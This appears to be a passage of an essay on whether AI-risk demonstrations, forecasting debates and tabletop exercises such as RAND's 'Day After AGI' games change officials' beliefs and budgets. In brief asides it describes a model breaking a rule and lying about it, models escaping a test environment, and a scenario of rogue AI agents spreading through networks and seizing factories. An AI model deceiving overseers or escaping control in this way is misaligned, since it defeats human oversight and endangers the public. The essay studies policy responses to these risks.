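The last row may be why some organisers would prefer not to say. A striking recording can come from a set of tests that, as a whole, should reassure the official. The figures assume that she knows the two failure rates and that the runs are independent. This is never quite true in practice, so a sensible official would change her view less than the table suggests.

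The objection is weaker when the dispute is about whether AI can do something at all. If an official doubts that a program can imitate her voice, one genuine success is enough to show that it can, however many failures came before. The number of attempts matters when she wants to know how often something happens, or whether it would happen without someone arranging the conditions. Apollo's experiment showed that a model could break a rule and lie about it in a situation that encouraged this, but it didn't show how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

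Unplanned incidents avoid part of the problem. Nobody arranged for OpenAI's models to break out of their test environment in July 2026, so the event was better evidence than a demonstration of the same behavior. But news reports are selective too, because uneventful tests rarely make the news.

### A vivid reminder of a known fact

Defenders of demonstrations can accept the arithmetic and reply that the purpose is to get people to act on what they already believe, not to supply evidence. An official may already believe that AI can imitate voices but never have got round to doing anything about it. Hearing a program speak in her own voice might make her act.

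Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance that criminals will use a fake voice to defraud her department next year, at a loss of 1,000. Requiring staff to call back before sending money would prevent half of the loss and cost 40 in lost time. The rule's expected benefit is 0.2 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 100, which exceeds its cost, so she should already have introduced it. If a demonstration leaves her probability at 20% but gets her to introduce the rule, it has corrected an underreaction by her own standard.

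The same fright can also mislead her. If the rule cost 150 instead of 40, she would be right not to adopt it, but a vivid demonstration could still make her do so, because feelings respond weakly to probabilities and costs. So vivid demonstrations help only people whose own figures already favour acting, and the organisers often don't know who those people are.

Comparing her probability before and after the demonstration would help show how it affected her. If she had fully expected it, Carlsmith's constraint implies that her probability should hardly change. If her probability stays the same and she acts, the demonstration probably worked as a reminder. If her probability jumps from 20% to 70% after a recording with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, the recording has misled her, even if it was entirely genuine.

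Explaining how a demonstration was staged need not spoil its effect, though organisers may fear that it will. Films frighten people who know that the actors are safe, and the delegates at the summit could watch a model lie while knowing that the company didn't exist.

A research group that hides how it staged a demonstration risks making officials distrust its later warnings. Suppose the group expects to brief the same officials five times, and each briefing is worth 10 if they trust the group. Concealing the failed runs makes the first briefing more dramatic and raises its value to 14, a gain of 4. If the officials find out, the other four briefings are worth only 5 each, a loss of 20. On average, the group loses more than it gains if the chance of discovery is above 20%. Even below that, concealment may do harm overall, because officials who feel tricked by one group are likely to trust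 other groups less too, including those that reported all their failed runs.

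## Do scenario exercises change what people do?

An official in a scenario exercise has to make decisions in front of colleagues who may disagree with her. Weber suggested using simulations to make the effects of climate change feel real, and the same idea could apply to AI. If experts underreact because they have only read about rapid progress, two hours in a simulated crisis might affect them more than another report would. To judge that, we first need to know how much people change in response to arguments alone.

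### Months of argument, few changed minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other risks. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money by persuading others. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the superforecasters' median probability fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the AI experts' stayed at 25%.

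The second figure, 25%, comes from only five AI experts, according to the breakdown in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). When the Institute repeated the question in a survey after the tournament, the median was 5% among 23 AI experts and 3% among 78 superforecasters. Respondents weren't rewarded for accuracy in that survey, and most of the 23 experts hadn't answered the first time, so it doesn't show that experts changed their minds. But the two groups may never have disagreed about growth as much as the tournament figures suggest.

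The failure to persuade is clearer for the risk of human extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody could embarrass them by checking a forecast about 2100. Participants may also have debated less than the exercise's four months suggest. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A participant recalls that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten most of what they had written.

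That excuse mostly does not apply to a second study, held in April and May 2023. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking by video. Each put in 25 to 100 hours, and both groups learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's went from 25% to 20%, and three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take notice of AI, not because of anything a sceptic had told them.

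Asterisk's explanation is that the arguments are weak, so people rely on their lifetime's experience of how the world changes. To raise a sceptic's estimate of the danger from 0.12% to 20%, an argument would have to be about 200 times as likely to come up if the danger were real as if it weren't (a likelihood ratio of about 200). Hardly any argument is that strong, because clever people can argue well for false conclusions. The sceptics did say they would be moved by real evidence of dangerous abilities, such as an AI system that copies itself and avoids being shut down.

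The track record doesn't settle which group should have changed its mind either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks at four AI test results from the tournament that were known by 2025. Superforecasters had given these outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But across the 38 questions with known answers, the more accurate forecasters were about as worried about the long run as the others.

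People can agree on what to do without agreeing on a forecast. One of the sceptics wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies as to a 25% chance, since both are far too high. Jhrosenberg and colleagues measured beliefs, so we don't know how many others would have backed the same policies despite very different forecasts.

Newcomers to the subject are easier to persuade than experts. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about the danger of superhuman AI, then answered a moderator's objections for about 35. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only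 a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

The speaker co-wrote the study, there was no control group, and everyone in the hall knew which answer he hoped for. Kestin and Soares also didn't ask what anyone did afterwards. Still, many officials know roughly as much about AI as those newcomers did. If a talk can change their minds, an exercise has to do more than a good briefing before we can credit the role-play with any effect.

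### Two hours on the National Security Council

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". They last two hours and players don't have to prepare. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which went as follows:

1. Ten to 16 players take the parts of the senior officials who advise the US President in a national security crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Players speak for their department's interests but don't have to imitate anyone who has held the post.
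2. An expert briefs them on events a few months in the future. A cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are happening around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible.
3. The players question the expert, discuss options that their imaginary staff have drawn up, and agree on advice for the President.
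4. The game jumps forward a week. The expert now tells them that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.
5. The players look back at their first advice and say what the President should do now.

In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. They couldn't prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so they looked for steps that made sense in every case, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

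In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the agents, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Every group thought international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and wanted a channel to Beijing set up before any such crisis.

An official could learn something useful from this without becoming any more worried. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that China would be behind such an attack, a 30% chance that a rogue AI would be, and a 20% chance that terrorists would be. The right response would prevent a loss of 100, and the wrong one would prevent nothing. If she has to guess, she blames China and prevents a loss of 50 on average. If she could identify the attacker quickly, she would prevent the full 100, so being able to do that is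 worth an extra 50 in a crisis. If she thinks such a crisis has a 4% chance of happening, the ability is worth 2 today, and she should pay for it if it costs 1.

Before the exercise, she may have assumed that the same response would work against any attacker, so identifying the attacker quickly would have looked worthless. Her estimate is still 4%, but she has changed her view of what a measure would achieve. She wasn't underreacting before, because nothing was worth buying on her old assumptions.

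We don't know whether real players reason like this afterwards. Notetakers recorded the players' discussions, and RAND's analysts picked out the issues, abilities and plans that came up. Smith and colleagues describe no survey of the players' beliefs before or after, no control group, and no check on what anyone did back at work. Notes were a reasonable method for them, because they wanted to find out what a government would need in such a crisis, not to change minds.

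The players were also less typical of government than their roles suggest. Of the 50 people in the four runs, 17 were current or former US officials, and 11 of them played in the same session. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, many of whom already worked on AI policy.

### RAND's other exercises

Girven, who works on RAND's programme, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. They totalled more than 1,400 player hours, or roughly 13 players at each two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports "hundreds" of simulations. In another scenario, China announces a $200 billion effort to build AGI within 12 months, while an American company claims to have already built it and asks the US government for help.

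*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, and several governments and other groups then race to get similar weapons. The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Such systems would also detect a natural outbreak, so an official could reasonably fund them even if she thought the AI part of the scenario was far-fetched.

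*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each had 15 to 20 players, all senior officials, who acted as cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. At first, the ministers could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer. They lost that option in the second turn, when an equally capable model appeared that anyone could download.

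The officials spent much of their time arguing about whether they were in a national crisis, and came away wanting thresholds agreed in advance. They also wanted their own means of testing AI models, because in the game they had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. These are sensible wishes, but they are easy to express at the end of an absorbing afternoon. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, few of the people who promised to sign a petition did. Ministries have budgets to defend and could easily fall as far short.

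There seems to be no controlled comparison of any AI scenario exercise, and no published case of a government tracing a budget or a law to one. The exercises could still have an undocumented effect, because officials rarely say in public where an idea came from and most of the exercises took place within the past two years.

### Races in *Intelligence Rising*

In *Intelligence Rising*, a longer-running game, players lead the US, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu as AI improves. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. Races between the teams made the game's world less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble maintaining them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change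 the course of a game.

This is roughly what we would expect from the two-company game, since players who can see the danger still have a reason to race. But the 43 games don't establish that competition, rather than disbelief, keeps people from acting. The designers built a game about a race, and players may race because that seems to be the purpose of the game or because it is more fun than pausing. Players also face none of the real consequences, such as losing a company or a salary if they slow down, or people dying if they don't.

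The evidence also comes from facilitators, who probably remember a dramatic treaty collapse better than a dull game in which the treaty held. They can report how people behaved during play. Researchers would have to follow up with players at work to learn whether those whose treaty collapsed later worked harder on verifying real ones.

### *AI 2027* and other written scenarios

A written scenario is cheaper than an exercise and can reach far more people. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional AI company month by month as its systems take over its research. In one of its two endings, the race continues and AI kills almost everyone, and in the other, the leading developers slow down and people survive.

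The evidence that *AI 2027* has influenced officials is thin. Vice President Vance read it, but nobody has shown that he did anything differently as a result. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report of a workshop they ran with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office, lists it among seven examples of AI scenario studies. The report urges governments to prepare now for AI at or above human level within five years, but *AI 2027* can't have shaped what the 30 or so participants said, because the workshop took place on 26 March 2025, about a week before the scenario came out.

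The workshop is weak evidence for exercises too. Participants could comment on a draft, but the report doesn't necessarily reflect all their views, and the organisers already worked on reducing global risks from AI.

Controlled evidence on written stories is scarce and discouraging. Aschenbrenner's scenario had no clear effect in Field's small experiment, but participants read for only five minutes, which is too short to become immersed. Researchers could repeat the test with *AI 2027* by giving one group of officials the full story and another a plain summary of the same forecast, then asking both groups how likely they think the forecast is and what they plan to do.

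### Simulated old age and a rehearsed pandemic

Researchers have tested simulated experience properly in other fields. In *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self*, Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned people to see either their present face or a version aged by several decades in a virtual-reality mirror. When asked how they would divide $1,000, those who saw the older face put an average of $172 into a retirement account, compared with $80 for the others.

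That is a large effect from a few minutes of simulation, and it didn't depend on learning new facts about ageing. But the money was imaginary, and participants answered right after the simulation. Simulation can also make people less cautious. In the first climate experiment by Dutt and Gonzalez, sampling simulated years made students more willing to wait when the risk was small. An AI exercise in which the crisis died down might likewise leave officials calmer than a briefing would.

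Governments have rehearsed for pandemics for much longer than for AI crises. In October 2016, about 950 people from British ministries, the health service and local government took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe influenza pandemic. Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19 heard that officials had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations by June 2020, when the first wave had already killed tens of thousands of people.

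The players in Cygnus had seen hospitals and care homes overwhelmed in the exercise, so a lack of simulated experience can't explain the delay. It happened partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. In Weber's terms, worry about leaving had displaced worry about a pandemic, but ministers may also have made a defensible choice about which danger was closer.

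After Cygnus, officials did draft emergency legislation, and the government drew on that draft for the Coronavirus Act of 2020. A draft law costs little and can be kept until it is needed, whereas spare capacity in care homes costs money every year. If AI exercises work the same way, we should expect them to produce plans and contact lists more readily than new laboratories. We can't say how many of the eight recommendations Britain would have carried out without Cygnus, because no similar country went through the same years without an exercise.

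### Who chose the crisis?

Exercise Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic, but a coronavirus caused the next one. British planners had assumed that a virus would spread whatever the government did, so their plans included little about how to stop it. The people who design an exercise decide which danger participants will take seriously, and they may choose the wrong one.

Designers of AI exercises may also choose the crisis they already fear. Smith and colleagues say they leaned towards the risk of losing control of AI. As in a scripted demonstration, the rogue agents would have appeared in the second turn whether or not such agents are ever likely to exist. Their appearance therefore gives a player no reason to think rogue agents more likely, though she may have learned a lot about how poorly prepared her department is.

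Designers can answer this criticism by varying the crisis, and to some extent they do. RAND has used at least nine scenarios, and Robot Insurgency keeps the culprit unknown for the first turn. The Canadian workshop went further by including a future in which AI stalls at about its present level. If officials who have played through a stall ask for as much money as those who have fought rogue agents, the designers' choice of crisis matters less than critics fear, though the result could also mean that people ask for money after any exercise.

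Attendance is also selective. RAND started with officials whose offices dealt with AI, then added people recommended by earlier invitees and its own AI experts, and others who had shown an interest. These people may be more willing than their colleagues to fund AI preparations even without the exercise, so we can't treat differences between them and officials who didn't attend as an effect of the exercise. RAND could reasonably argue for training them first because they would handle a real crisis.

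The remaining objection is that exercises can make a scenario seem more likely than it is. People tend to judge what they can easily imagine as more likely, and a detailed story is easier to imagine than a bare forecast, even though each detail makes the story less likely. For Robot Insurgency to come true, AI agents have to become capable enough, escape control, spread without anyone noticing, attack physical systems, and hide their origin for a week. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵). Someone who has just played through all five steps in two hours might put it at 20%.

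Girven answers that the goal is preparedness, not prediction. A team that can quickly identify an attacker would help in many crises that differ from the script, and their combined probability may be far above 3%. This works as long as the players don't let the story sway their forecasts. That is hard, but organizers can easily check by asking for a probability before and after the exercise. A higher second estimate wouldn't always be a mistake, because someone who had never thought about AI agents in the power grid may have started too low. An afternoon spent working through the steps could bring her estimate closer to a careful forecaster's.

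### A trial with real budgets

Researchers could learn much more from a randomized trial. They could recruit government offices that want to take part, such as health departments, energy regulators and city administrations, and randomly choose half to send people to a two-hour exercise. The other half would get a two-hour briefing from the same experts, with the same facts and list of possible measures, and a promise of an exercise the following year. Keen offices would then be about equally common in both groups.

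Before the draw, each official would write down how likely she thinks an AI crisis is, how much damage it would do, which measures would help and what they would cost. She would answer again a week after the session. A year later, people who don't know which offices played would examine budgets, written plans and staff lists for changes that the researchers had specified in advance. They could also hold a surprise drill, because an office may write a plan that nobody can follow.

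The trial wouldn't have to be enormous. If 20% of the briefed offices had funded a new measure after a year and the exercise raised that to 40%, about 80 offices in each group would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Seven exercises with 12 offices each would cover 80 offices, but in practice researchers would need more, because offices at the same table might all follow its most forceful speaker. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take about 290 offices in each group, which is still feasible for a programme that has run hundreds of games.

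The forecasts matter as much as the budgets, because they help to explain why the exercise worked or didn't:

| Forecasts, compared with the briefed group | Money and plans after a year | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | More | Players acted on what they already believed, or learned that a measure works better than they thought |
| Higher | More | The exercise persuaded them, rightly or wrongly |
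| Higher | Same | They became more worried, but something else stopped them |
| Same | Same | The role-play added nothing to the briefing |

The officials' other answers would separate the two possibilities in the first row. If an official had written before the exercise that a measure was worth more than it cost, but funded it only after playing, she had been underreacting by her own standard and the exercise corrected that. If she had thought the measure useless before playing, she had learned something from the exercise. In the second row, researchers would have to check whether the new forecasts were more accurate. They could include some questions that resolve within the year, such as how many serious AI-enabled cyberattacks will occur, and see which group's forecasts were closer.

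More spending on AI wouldn't be a success by itself, because an office might pay for its AI plan by cutting flood defences that were worth more. The examiners should therefore record what each office gave up. A third group could play a scenario in which AI progress stalls and an ordinary crisis occurs. If those offices also spent more on AI a year later, the players would probably be responding to two hours of attention from well-known experts, and a cheaper meeting might work as well.
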